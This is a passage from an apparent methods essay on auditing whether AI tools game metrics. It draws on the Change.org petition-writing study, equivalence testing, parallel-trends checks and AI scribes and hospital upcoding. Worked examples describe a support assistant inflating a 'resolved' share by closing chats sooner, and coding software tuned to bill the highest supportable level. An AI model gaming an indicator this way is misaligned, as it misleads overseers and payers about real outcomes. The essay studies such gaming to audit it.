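Suppose a Belgian manager buys a similar assistant in the same month as the Irish launch, with the same effects. Belgium makes up half of synthetic Ireland, so the synthetic average rises by 6 points on the indicator and by 0.25 on the outcome. The auditor then estimates effects of 6 and 0.25 instead of 12 and 0.5, and a shortfall of 3.35 instead of 6.7. In general, if donors with a total weight of w adopt an equivalent tool, all three estimates shrink by the fraction w. A company could therefore appear to game its metric less because its neighbours had started gaming theirs.

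If the donor's tool works differently, the error can go the other way. Suppose the Belgian assistant raises the resolved share by 4 points and the outcome by 6. The estimates for Ireland become 10 and −2.5, and the shortfall grows to 8.5. The improvement in Belgium alone makes customers in Ireland appear to be worse off.

Removing Belgium from the donor pool solves the problem if a weighted average of the remaining countries still matches the treated country's trend before treatment. Otherwise, the auditor can end the analysis on the day Belgium adopted its tool. Neither remedy works for public chatbots, because people in every country can use them.

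### An AI writing tool on Change.org

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studies a rollout of this kind. In 2023 the petition site Change.org introduced a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that drafts a petition from a short description. After a trial from April to September, everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada got access at the start of October. Australians did not get it until late December, for internal logistical reasons, so for eleven weeks only the other three countries had the tool.

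The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions posted between 2022 and 2024. Their main analysis covers English-language petitions from the four countries, with 237,020 from the 65 weeks before the trial and 42,111 from the eleven weeks. It leaves out the trial period because they could not tell who had access. Australia had no access during the period, and the launch happened at the same time in the other three countries, so the analysis avoids the problem of staggered launches.

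Corpus and colleagues chose length, reading level and variety of vocabulary as text measures because these had predicted a petition's success before the tool arrived. Their preregistered main outcome was the share of petitions with at least one comment within 30 days. The table shows the estimated effects of access to the tool with two intervals, one allowing for shocks that hit all countries in the same month and the other for lasting shocks within a country.

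| Measure | Before | Effect | 95% interval, by month | 95% interval, by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, words | 110 | +53.6 | 47.1 to 60.2 | 39.0 to 68.2 |
| Median reading level, school grades | 8 | +1.49 | 1.14 to 1.83 | 1.28 to 1.69 |
| Variety of vocabulary, 0 to 1 | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.047 to 0.050 | 0.042 to 0.055 |
| At least one comment | 35% | −2.51 points | −6.36 to 1.34 | −8.31 to 3.29 |
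| At least ten signatures | 39% | −5.33 points | entirely below zero (p = 0.001) | −11.61 to 0.95 |

Petitions became harder to read and about 50% longer, and the average similarity between two petitions rose by 23%. These changes in the text are clear with either interval, but the fall in signatures is significant only with the first. The second interval is better suited to a tool that Change.org released by country, but four countries are too few to calculate it reliably. An equivalence test is needed to determine whether the result for comments counts as flat.

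The later Australian launch supports the finding about the text. When the first three countries got the tool in October, the share of petition titles containing "implement" jumped there from under 1% to 4–5%. The same jump happened in Australia around December, when the tool launched there. An unrelated change in writing habits is unlikely to have followed both dates.

The outcomes depend more heavily on Australia as the only control. If something discouraged Australians from commenting that autumn, it could hide a fall elsewhere, and a popular Australian campaign could create the appearance of one. The seasons also differ, since the Australian school year ends in December and schools are among the site's most common topics. Corpus and colleagues tested a false launch in October 2022 and found no significant effects, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. They also compared each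 of the three countries with Australia separately and got consistent results.

Their synthetic controls used Australia, New Zealand and India as donors for each country that had the tool. The estimates were similar in direction and size to the main ones, but they add little certainty about the outcomes. The researchers had excluded New Zealand and India from the main analysis because those countries' earlier trends did not match, and with three donors a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.25.

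Some Australians also wrote petitions with AI, though they didn't have Change.org's tool. In the last week of the comparison, a classifier labeled 67.9% of petitions in the countries with the tool as AI-written, and 27.7% in Australia. Some of these labels are wrong, since the classifier also flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Corpus and colleagues expected people to use outside chatbots equally everywhere, which would leave the estimates unaffected. But some people with access to the built-in tool probably used it instead of a chatbot. If so, the study compares places with more and less AI writing, and understates the difference between using AI and not using it.

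### Did the writers change?

Average outcomes could have stayed low because the tool attracted less skilled writers, even if it helped each of them. To test this, the researchers predicted the weekly number of writers from earlier trends and data from countries without the tool. The actual number was 354 below the prediction, well within the 95% interval of −2,167 to 1,263.

The kinds of people writing may have changed even though their number held steady. The share who were new to the site fell from 93% to 88%, and the share of petitions that named a decision-maker fell from 21% to 11%. When Corpus and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the changes in the text remained but the outcomes no longer moved in a clear direction. They treat this result with caution because the tool itself may have changed some of the characteristics they adjusted for.

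They also followed 4,611 people who wrote two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who had the tool only for the second petition, second petitions were 39% longer than first ones, and the share with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. In the statistical model, the odds of a comment fell by 25%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI access is associated with worse outcomes, but the odds also fell by about 18% for people who never had the tool and by 34% for people who had it both times.

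The proper comparison is between people who gained access to the tool and those who never had it. The difference in their declines is −0.09 on the model's log scale, with a standard error of 0.12, which is easily compatible with no effect. The same comparison shows a clear increase in length of about 31%. The data on repeat writers therefore confirm that the tool changed the text, but not that it harmed the outcomes.

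### When good writing stopped predicting success

Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on five-point scales without knowing which communities the petitions came from. Average writing quality rose from 2.73 before the trial to 3.43 after the full launch, and persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. These are plain before-and-after comparisons, so the spread of outside chatbots may account for part of the rise.

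One extra point of persuasiveness was associated with 2.4 times the odds of a comment before the tool, but only 1.2 times afterwards. For writing quality, the odds ratio fell from 1.5 to 0.9, although that change could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Longer petitions had also been more likely to get a comment, but with the tool this advantage levelled off at the lengths the tool typically produces. Petitions of 97 to 130 words then did at least as well as those of 167 to 200.

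If the old relationship had held, a rise of 0.66 points in persuasiveness would, by a rough calculation, have lifted the share of petitions with a comment from 35% to about 49%. Allowing for uncertainty in the slope, the predicted gain is between 7 and 21 percentage points. The estimated effect of access was −2.5 percentage points, and the top of its interval by month is 1.3, which is still below the predicted range.

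But the old relationship was only a correlation among 203 petitions. People who cared deeply about a cause probably wrote longer, better petitions and also sent them to more friends. If the sharing brought in the comments, good writing never caused much of the success it predicted. The tool then helped everyone write such petitions without making them care more, and the correlation collapsed. Because of this confounded slope, discussed earlier, the true loss may be much smaller than roughly 14 points.

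Corpus and colleagues offer three explanations for the missing gain. One possibility they suggest is that people feel less ownership of a text that AI wrote for them, so they are less committed to it and promote it less. This fits earlier research, which found that petitions get most of their signatures through social networks, news coverage and direct requests. It would also explain why better text did not help, since few people would have seen it. But Corpus and colleagues had no data on sharing.

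Alternatively, the tool may have improved the petitions' style but not their substance. A short description may leave out the local facts that persuade neighbours or a town council. The median concreteness score for titles did fall slightly, from 3.63 to 3.50. The raters found the arguments more convincing, but as outsiders they could not judge whether a petition had missed the point of a local dispute.

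Readers may also have suspected AI and trusted the petitions less. This is less likely because Change.org did not tell them about the tool during the eleven weeks, but they could have recognized a familiar AI style. The company could test all three explanations with its records. If writers promoted their petitions less, visits per petition should have fallen. If readers found the text hollow or suspicious, visits should have held steady while fewer visitors signed.

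Competition for attention may explain why new apps did not raise total app use. It seems less important on Change.org, because most readers probably come to support a particular petition rather than to browse.

### Whether this was metric gaming

Metric gaming requires an indicator by which someone judges the system. The researchers chose the text measures, and nothing in the study suggests that Change.org rewarded anyone for long petitions or a varied vocabulary. The writers presumably wanted signatures. On this evidence, the study shows a proxy failing rather than metric gaming. Features that used to predict success became easy to produce and stopped predicting it, although nobody had made them a target.

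The same data would support a claim of metric gaming if Change.org judged its tool by how compelling the drafts looked, because the tool raised that measure without a matching rise in support for the petitions. By early 2025 the company's home page promised help to "create a compelling petition in minutes", and by early 2026 some visitors could start a petition there only with AI. An outsider cannot tell which measure, if any, persuaded the company to expand the tool.

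## Showing that the outcome stayed flat

In the running example, the share of customers who did not return rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.5. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. But it also includes 2, so the company could still reply that the share may have risen by 2 points. To claim that the outcome stayed flat, the auditor has to show that any gain was too small to matter.

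### Why a non-significant result is not enough

An estimate can fail to reach significance because the effect is tiny or because the data are poor. Suppose the company tracks returns for only a small sample of customers, which raises the standard error from 1.02 to 3 points. If the assistant delivered the 7.2-point gain that the historical slope predicts, the audit would still find no significant effect about a third of the time. An auditor who took that result as proof of a flat outcome would accuse an honest company of gaming. Noisier data would make this mistake more likely, because a real gain would reach significance less often.

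Economists often make this mistake. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of leading journals and found that more than 72% were stated without qualification. He reproduced 876 estimates behind 135 of the claims and tested whether the data could rule out effects of a size researchers conventionally call small. The data could not do so for between 36% and 63% of the estimates, depending on how he measured effect size.

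### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter and abandons that assumption only if the data rule it out. If Δ is the smallest effect that matters, the two hypotheses are

H₀: τ_Y ≤ −Δ or τ_Y ≥ Δ

H₁: −Δ < τ_Y < Δ

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests. The estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors above −Δ and at least 1.645 below Δ, which is equivalent to the 90% interval lying inside the bounds. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% error rate. The overall error rate stays at 5% because both tests have to succeed.

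Here the auditor takes half of the expected gain, 3.6 points, as Δ. The table applies the test to four invented results.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | −1.2 to 2.2 | Flat |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | −4.4 to 5.4 | Inconclusive |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Flat, although significantly above zero |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 to 7.6 | A gain large enough to matter |

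The first two estimates are identical and neither is significant, but only the first supports the claim that the outcome stayed flat. With the second, the auditor has to report that the audit was inconclusive.

For a gaming claim, the upper end of the 90% interval matters most because the data rule out any gain above it. The auditor should always report this number. In the first row it is 2.2 points, or 30% of the expected gain. If the interval ran from −6 to −4, the outcome would have fallen instead of staying flat, and the auditor could rule out a gain even more firmly.

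### Where the bounds come from

The bounds should be based on the gain expected from the indicator. A common convention instead treats any effect below 0.2 standard deviations as small. For a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" 70% of the time, one standard deviation is 46 points, so the conventional bound would be 9.2 points, more than the entire expected gain of 7.2 points. If an assistant delivered that entire gain, with a standard error of 1.02 points, the 90% interval would run from 5.5 to 8.9 points. Because this interval falls within the conventional bounds, the assistant would count as having no effect.

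Setting the bound at half of the expected gain is still a judgment. A gain of 3 points would help customers, so "flat" here means only that the outcome rose by less than half of the gain predicted from the indicator. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) point out in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a bound that is too small leaves the test with little power, and one that is too large makes the claim meaningless. An auditor who chooses the bound after seeing the interval can get either verdict. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent people, such as experts or those affected, for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The auditor could ask support managers and a consumer group before the company hands over the later outcomes.

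The figure of 3.6 is itself an estimate, since it depends on the slope and on the indicator's rise. The auditor can therefore fix the rule in advance, "half of b·τ_M", and test the difference directly:

D = ½·b·τ_M − τ_Y = 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1

If the estimates' errors are uncorrelated, the standard errors used earlier (1.0 for τ_M, 0.15 for b and 1.02 for τ_Y) give D a variance of 0.09 + 0.81 + 1.04 = 1.94 and a standard error of 1.39. The lower end of the 90% interval is 3.1 − 1.645 × 1.39, or about 0.8, which is above zero, so the data still rule out a gain of half the expected size.

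A confounded slope is a bigger threat. If the true slope is 0.3, the expected gain is 3.6 points and the bound falls to 1.8, below the interval's upper end of 2.2. The claim that the outcome stayed flat holds only for slopes above about 0.36. The claim that it fell short of the expected gain holds for slopes down to about 0.21, so an auditor who doubts the slope should claim only a shortfall.

If nobody set a bound in advance, the auditor can report which effect sizes the data rule out without declaring the outcome flat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade text, calls one result inconclusive because the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for bounds chosen after seeing the data.

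### Checking in advance whether the data can answer

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant in at least 80% of repetitions. It is about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). The auditor can calculate it before seeing any post-launch outcomes, because pre-launch records show how much the outcome normally varies.

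An equivalence test has its own power. If the true effect is zero, the probability of showing that it lies within the bounds is

2Φ(Δ/SE − 1.645) − 1

SE is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the formula gives a negative number, the probability is zero. The table uses the earlier interrupted time series, in which single months scatter by about 1.2 points around the trend, and adds the small sample of customers. Δ is 3.6 points.

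| Data on each side of the launch | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of showing a true zero to be flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.9 | 65% |
| 12 months | 1.0 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 24 months | 0.7 | 2.0 | over 99% |
| 12 months, few customers tracked | 3.0 | 8.4 | 0% |

In the last row, the 90% interval extends 4.9 points on each side of the estimate, so it can never fit within bounds of ±3.6 points. The auditor could have known this before asking for the later data and asked the company to track more customers. Autocorrelation makes the true standard errors larger than these, and the auditor can estimate by how much using placebo launch dates in the old data.

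### Slow outcomes

Old records also show how long to wait for an outcome. Among Change.org petitions that ever received a comment, Corpus and colleagues found that only 0.26% received the first one more than 30 days after posting, so their 30-day window missed almost no first comments. The support auditor can check old records for the share of repeat contacts that came after 14 days. If it was a third, a 14-day window is too short.

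The assistant might also delay customers' return without solving their problems. If it offers temporary fixes, customers who used to return on day 10 might return on day 20, and the 14-day measure would show an improvement that doesn't exist. Repeating the analysis with a 60-day window would count these later returns.

A claim that the outcome was flat applies only to a particular date. In the earlier example of an assistant that kept improving, an auditor who found the outcome flat in the launch month would have been right, but the effect on the outcome grew from 0.5 points to 3.8 after 11 months, above the bound of 3.6.

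Some outcomes take years to observe. Wisconsin predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will graduate, which isn't known until roughly five to eight years later. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomized trial of similar warning systems, which measured results in 73 schools after a year. Chronic absence fell slightly, while suspensions and low grades did not measurably change. These results could not show whether more pupils would eventually graduate.

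Until the main outcome is available, the auditor can report the effects on the indicator and any early outcomes, with intervals, and say when the main outcome is due. The auditor should not substitute a prediction based on the indicator, because the audit is meant to test whether the indicator still predicts the outcome.

Checking every month and stopping as soon as the interval fits within the bounds would raise the error rate above 5%. Evaluators can avoid this by setting one date for the final analysis in the plan, or by using a test designed for repeated checks, such as the one in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025).

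### Noisy and rare outcomes

Random noise, such as a small sample, widens the interval but does not shift the estimate on average. Errors in recording a yes-or-no outcome can also shrink the estimate:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share missed − share falsely recorded)

Suppose the company misses 30% of returning customers because they use another email address, and wrongly records a return for 10% of those who did not return. A true gain of 7.2 points then appears as 7.2 × 0.6, or about 4.3. If the historical slope came from the same flawed records, it is too small by the same factor, so the expected gain needs no adjustment. If the slope came from a careful survey, the auditor has to shrink the 3.6-point bound to about 2.16. The interval then narrowly fails the test, because its upper end is 2.18. The formula assumes that the error rates did not change at the launch.

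It is hard to show that a rare outcome stayed flat. Suppose one chat in 1,000 leads to a complaint to a consumer body, and the auditor has 100,000 chats from each period. That gives about 100 complaints before the launch and 100 after it. The difference has a standard error of about 14, so the minimum detectable effect is 40 complaints, a change of 40%.

Change.org presented the same difficulty, since writers declared victory for only 1.38% of petitions, some of which had no signatures. Corpus and colleagues instead measured whether a petition received at least one comment or ten signatures. This makes the estimates more precise, but a comment is much further from what the writer wanted than a victory is.

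### When trends may not be parallel

The intervals so far allow only for chance. A difference-in-differences estimate also depends on parallel trends. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, split each period's estimate into two parts:

β_t = τ_t + δ_t

Here τ_t is the effect of the system and δ_t is the difference in trends. Before the launch the effect is zero, so the earlier estimates reveal how much the trends used to differ. The researchers propose two ways to limit the difference afterwards:

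- *Relative magnitudes*: the difference shifts between periods by no more than M̄ times the largest shift before the launch.
- *Smoothness*: the slope of the difference changes by no more than M per period. If M is zero, the old divergence continues in a straight line.

Suppose the gap in outcomes between Ireland and Belgium never shifted by more than 0.8 points from one year to the next before the launch. If M̄ is 1, a shift in the launch year could have raised or lowered the estimate by up to 0.8. The 90% interval then widens from [−1.2, 2.2] to [−2.0, 3.0], which is still inside the bounds. The claim of flatness fails once M̄ exceeds about 1.8. In the second year, even if M̄ is 1, the shifts can add up to 1.6 points. The upper end then rises to 3.8, which is outside the bounds, so the result is inconclusive. These figures are a little optimistic because the full method also allows for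 chance error in measuring the earlier shifts.

A claim that an effect exists fails when the widened interval reaches zero. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, found that the estimated effect on daily comments stayed significant only up to an M̄ of 0.30, and the effect on the number of people commenting up to 0.50. For a claim of flatness, the auditor should instead raise the allowed violation until the interval crosses Δ or −Δ, as *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) recommends for a related problem.

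Widening intervals weaken the evidence that an outcome stayed flat, even if they include zero, because they also include larger changes. *The Structural Bite* (2026), a Spanish minimum-wage study, mistakenly treats such intervals as support for its finding that no jobs were lost, although they include larger job losses as they widen.

The relative magnitudes and smoothness restrictions can also disagree. In one test in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), an effect of about 7% looked robust under relative magnitudes up to an M̄ of 1.2, while the smoothness restriction was uninformative. A closer look at the groups suggested an effect near zero. The paper recommends reporting results under both restrictions.

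A study of university grades shows how much a claim that a measure stayed flat can depend on trends. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT let students earn higher grades without learning more. Grades are the indicator here, so a flat result would be evidence against gaming. The study uses records of 138,386 students to compare courses that relied more on work AI could do, such as take-home essays, with courses that relied more on supervised exams. Because the pandemic had also changed grading, the study includes one estimate that assumes its effects had faded and another that assumes they had lasted.

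The estimates were 0.010 and 0.071 points on a four-point grade scale. The second is significantly above zero, but the upper ends of the two 90% intervals, 0.084 and 0.109, are both less than half of the 0.3-point step from B to B+, so the effect is small by that standard. However, an earlier Texas study with a related measure found an increase of 0.12. If the bound were half of that increase, or 0.06, both results would be inconclusive.

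Allowing for different trends weakens the claim much more. In the researchers' semester-by-semester analysis, the 95% interval was −0.080 to 0.088 under parallel trends. It widened to −0.528 to 0.580, almost two grade steps in each direction, when they allowed a departure from parallel trends as large as the largest one before the pandemic. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues accept that this is not a precise zero and conclude only that they have no robust evidence of an increase.

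### Testing a design's assumptions

Auditors can make the same mistake when they check a design. A common practice is to test whether trends differed before the launch and to proceed if the difference is not significant. In the university study, this test had only a 50% chance of detecting a steady divergence large enough to bias the estimate by 0.121 points. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds that keeping only the analyses that pass introduces its own bias.

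*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes tests that pass only if the data show that any difference in trends before treatment was negligible. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) applies the two one-sided tests to every period before treatment and requires all of them to pass. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) instead reports an equivalence interval, so readers can judge whether the remaining difference matters. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) offers intervals that stay valid after such a check, provided the true violation is not too close to the acceptable limit.

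*Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hartman, 2020) develops equivalence tests for covariate balance and for the density of cases at the cutoff. Hartman re-examined 24 balance checks from a study of close elections and found that eight of the estimated jumps exceeded 2.5 percentage points. The original study had reported only p-values, which don't show how large the jumps were. *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald) applies a similar test for sorting to data from 36 publications.

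In the support example, suppose 520 of the 1,000 chats nearest the cutoff lie above it. The 90% interval for that share runs from 49.4% to 54.6%. The auditor can rule out a share above 55%, but not one of 54%, and has to decide whether a 54% share could produce the jump in the resolved share.

### What Change.org and Wisconsin can exclude

The published results for Change.org's AI writing tool and Wisconsin's dropout warnings are precise enough to rule out some effects but not others. The table gives 90% intervals, in percentage points, calculated from those results.

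| Result | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change.org, at least one comment (errors by month) | −2.5 | −5.7 to 0.7 |
| Change.org, at least one comment (errors by country) | −2.5 | −6.8 to 1.8 |
| Change.org, at least ten signatures (errors by country) | −5.3 | −10.0 to −0.7 |
| Wisconsin, high-risk label | 4.8 | −0.9 to 10.5 |
| Wisconsin, moderate-risk label | 2.2 | −1.9 to 6.3 |

The rise in the petitions' persuasiveness predicted a gain in comments of 7 to 21 points. Even half of the lowest figure, 3.5 points, is above both intervals for comments, so the data rule out a gain that large if Australia is a fair comparison. They do not rule out a fall of 5 points, or one in seven of the petitions that used to get a comment, so they do not show that comments stayed flat. For signatures, the interval rules out any gain.

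Wisconsin's results are inconclusive. They are consistent with the high-risk label having no effect or raising graduation by 10 percentage points, and there is no historical slope from which to derive a bound. If 5 points is the smallest effect that matters, the label's confidence interval is too wide to fit between -5 and 5 points, whatever the estimate. A true gain of 5 points would have reached statistical significance only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 7,100 students near the cutoff instead of 1,888.

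## Telling gaming from better recording, with hospital billing as the case

Even if an auditor shows that the indicator rose and, with an equivalence test, that the outcome stayed flat, the cause may not be gaming. The company may have begun to record successes it used to miss. The mix of cases may have changed, the outcome may have had little room to improve, or a harm may have cancelled out a benefit. For example, bills rose as American hospitals adopted AI tools that write medical notes and suggest billing codes, and insurers and hospitals now disagree about whether the higher bills reflect more accurate patient records.

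### Innocent explanations and their checks

Suppose human agents often forgot to mark solved chats as resolved, while the assistant always marks them. The share of chats marked resolved could rise from 62% to 74% with no change in how many problems the company solves. This fits the literal definition of metric gaming, since the indicator rises and the outcome does not. But the new figure is more accurate, so an accusation of gaming would be unfair.

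Expert reviewers can tell fuller recording from gaming by reading a random sample of chats from before and after the launch, with the dates and statuses hidden, and judging whether each chat solved the customer's problem. If they judge that 74% did in both periods, the old figure of 62% was too low, which suggests fuller recording, whereas a result of 62% in both periods means the new figure of 74% is too high, which suggests gaming. The sample must include chats marked as unresolved, because any successes that agents forgot to record are among them.

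A check that takes less work is to use a negative control outcome, a measure that should change under one explanation but not the other. Suppose agents also have to record the product's model number, which doesn't affect anyone's pay. If the assistant keeps better records in general, more chats should have a model number too. If only the field that determines the vendor's fee has improved, better record-keeping is a less likely explanation.

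A change in the mix of chats can produce the same numbers. Suppose 90% of delivery questions end as resolved and 50% of all other questions do, while 70% of customers in each group do not return. If delivery questions grow from 30% of chats to 60%, the resolved share rises from 62% to 74% and the share of customers who do not return stays at 70%, even though neither group's rates have changed. To check for this, the auditor can weight each topic by its share of chats before the launch, or follow a fixed cohort of customers who used the service before then. The topic labels must come from the same source throughout, since an assistant that assigns its own labels could move chats between groups.

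The outcome may also have had little room to improve. If 30 of every 100 customers return, and 28 of those have a broken device that only a repair can fix, perfect answers could raise the outcome by only 2 points, far less than the 7.2 that the historical slope predicts. To test this explanation, the auditor can look only at problems that an answer could solve, and compare groups of customers for whom the assistant handled many chats with groups for whom it handled few. If the outcome improved more in the groups with many chats, the overall result was flat for lack of room, but if it stayed flat for these problems too, the auditor can rule that explanation out.

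Comparing versions can help find the cause. If 9 of the 12 points appeared with an update that only shortened the timeout, and updates that improved the answers added little, most of the rise came from closing chats sooner.

A small average effect can also hide a benefit to some customers and a harm to others. Suppose the assistant raises the outcome by 6 points for the half of customers with simple questions and lowers it by 5 points for the half with complicated questions, whom it sometimes misleads. The average effect is 0.5 points, as in the running example. If the plan named the two groups in advance, the auditor can estimate their effects separately. The auditor can then ask the company to withdraw the assistant from complicated questions, which should raise the overall gain to 3 points. Withdrawing it from all chats would be less informative, because the resolved share would fall back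 to 62% whether the assistant had been gaming the metric or recording successes more fully.

### How a medical note becomes a payment

An American doctor usually bills an office visit at one of several levels, based on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Each level is assigned a number of relative value units, which the insurer multiplies by a dollar rate. Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, paid about $32 per unit in 2025.

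Hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each admission. The patient's main problem places the admission in a diagnosis-related group, and secondary diagnoses can move it into a better-paid tier. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as complications that can do this. Adding one to the bill can raise the payment even if the patient received the same care.

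AI can affect both kinds of bill. An AI scribe drafts the note from the conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor should check it before signing. A coding tool searches notes and test results for further diagnoses that the hospital could bill for.

Auditors use coded complexity as an indicator of how ill patients are and how much care they need. Billing for more complexity than the patient's condition or care justifies is called upcoding. But Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes, so coded complexity may rise because those conditions are now being recorded. They cite a study at Texas Oncology in which scribes increased the average number of recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit, an increase that could reflect either upcoding or more complete notes.

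### Scribes at the University of California San Francisco

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians and about 1.2 million visits at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. The study used difference-in-differences to compare the billing of the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with that of the other 867.

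| Measure | Effect of adopting a scribe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relative value units per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Relative value units per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims with a denial | No difference | |

At Medicare's rates, the weekly increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician. According to UCSF's summary, relative value units rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, which is real work. Only the other half, from billing more per visit, could be upcoding.

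That half might reflect more services, fuller notes or exaggerated notes, and the billing records would look the same in each case. Holmgren and colleagues therefore leave the question to further research. The steady denial rate does not settle it, because insurers check whether the note supports the code, and a scribe makes the note more detailed. The denial rate may also leave out claims that an insurer paid at a lower level instead of refusing.

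The study adjusted for how ill each patient had been over the previous year, using a score based on recorded diagnoses. If scribes led physicians to record more diagnoses, adopters' patients would gradually look sicker in the records, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect. The effect also grew over time, and the study used the older regression for staggered adoption, which can understate such effects.

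Physicians chose whether and when to start, so self-selection may distort the estimate even though the two groups' billing moved in parallel before adoption. Holmgren and colleagues also work for the university whose clinics earn the extra revenue, although they do not claim it was justified.

Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a later study of five hospitals, in which scribes were associated with half an additional visit a week. The effects were larger among heavier users, which is evidence that scribes caused the changes. But this comparison can't separate accurate recording from upcoding, because heavier use would increase both.

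Randomization removes self-selection. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, a trial at the Wisconsin health system randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22 that started using a scribe at different times. Consultant360 reports that the clinicians wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the scribe, and that diagnosis codes "improved significantly". But calling the change an improvement also requires comparing the codes with what happened in the visits.

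### Six health systems and a change in the rules

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Trilliant Health sells health-care data and analysis, and hospitals are among its customers. The table shows the share of office visits that each system billed at the two highest levels.

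| System | Established patients, 2018 | 2024 | New patients, 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, in the middle of this period. The new rules put less weight on the written history and examination and more on the complexity of the decisions or the total time. They also abolished the lowest level for new patients, a change Trilliant Health accounted for. But all six systems faced the new rules and adopted scribes, so without a comparison group the study cannot separate the effect of the scribes from that of the rules.

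High-level billing was also rising elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that the second-highest level for established patients grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physicians' offices nationally between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase, for one level alone, is close to the two smallest increases among established patients in the six systems, 7.4 and 7.6 points.

Between 2021 and 2024, when the new rules were already in effect, high-level billing for established patients still rose in every category of diagnosis, by about 2 points for ear diseases and by 16 points for a category that includes routine check-ups. This is better evidence that something other than the new rules contributed, although doctors may have needed several years to adapt to them.

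Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among toolmakers or among doctors at unrelated health systems. Metric gaming does not require a conspiracy, because all six systems face the same payment rules and a vendor can, without anyone lying, set its software to look for the highest billing level that a note will support. Trilliant Health's Oakes similarly said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that the effect depends largely on how the tools are tuned.

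An auditor could therefore compare two versions of a scribe, one that only writes notes and one that also suggests codes. If billing levels rise only when the scribe suggests codes, fuller notes alone do not explain the rise.

### Anemia codes after childbirth

The most detailed case against the hospitals comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that save money if hospitals bill for less complexity. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analyzed the insurers' hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex admissions grew most, their share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

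The researchers then looked at anemia caused by heavy bleeding in childbirth, because blood transfusion, a common treatment, is easy to identify in claims. They split hospitals into two groups, those where the share of maternity admissions with the anemia code had grown by at least 30% and all others.

| Hospitals | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
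| High growth in the code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Low growth in the code | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

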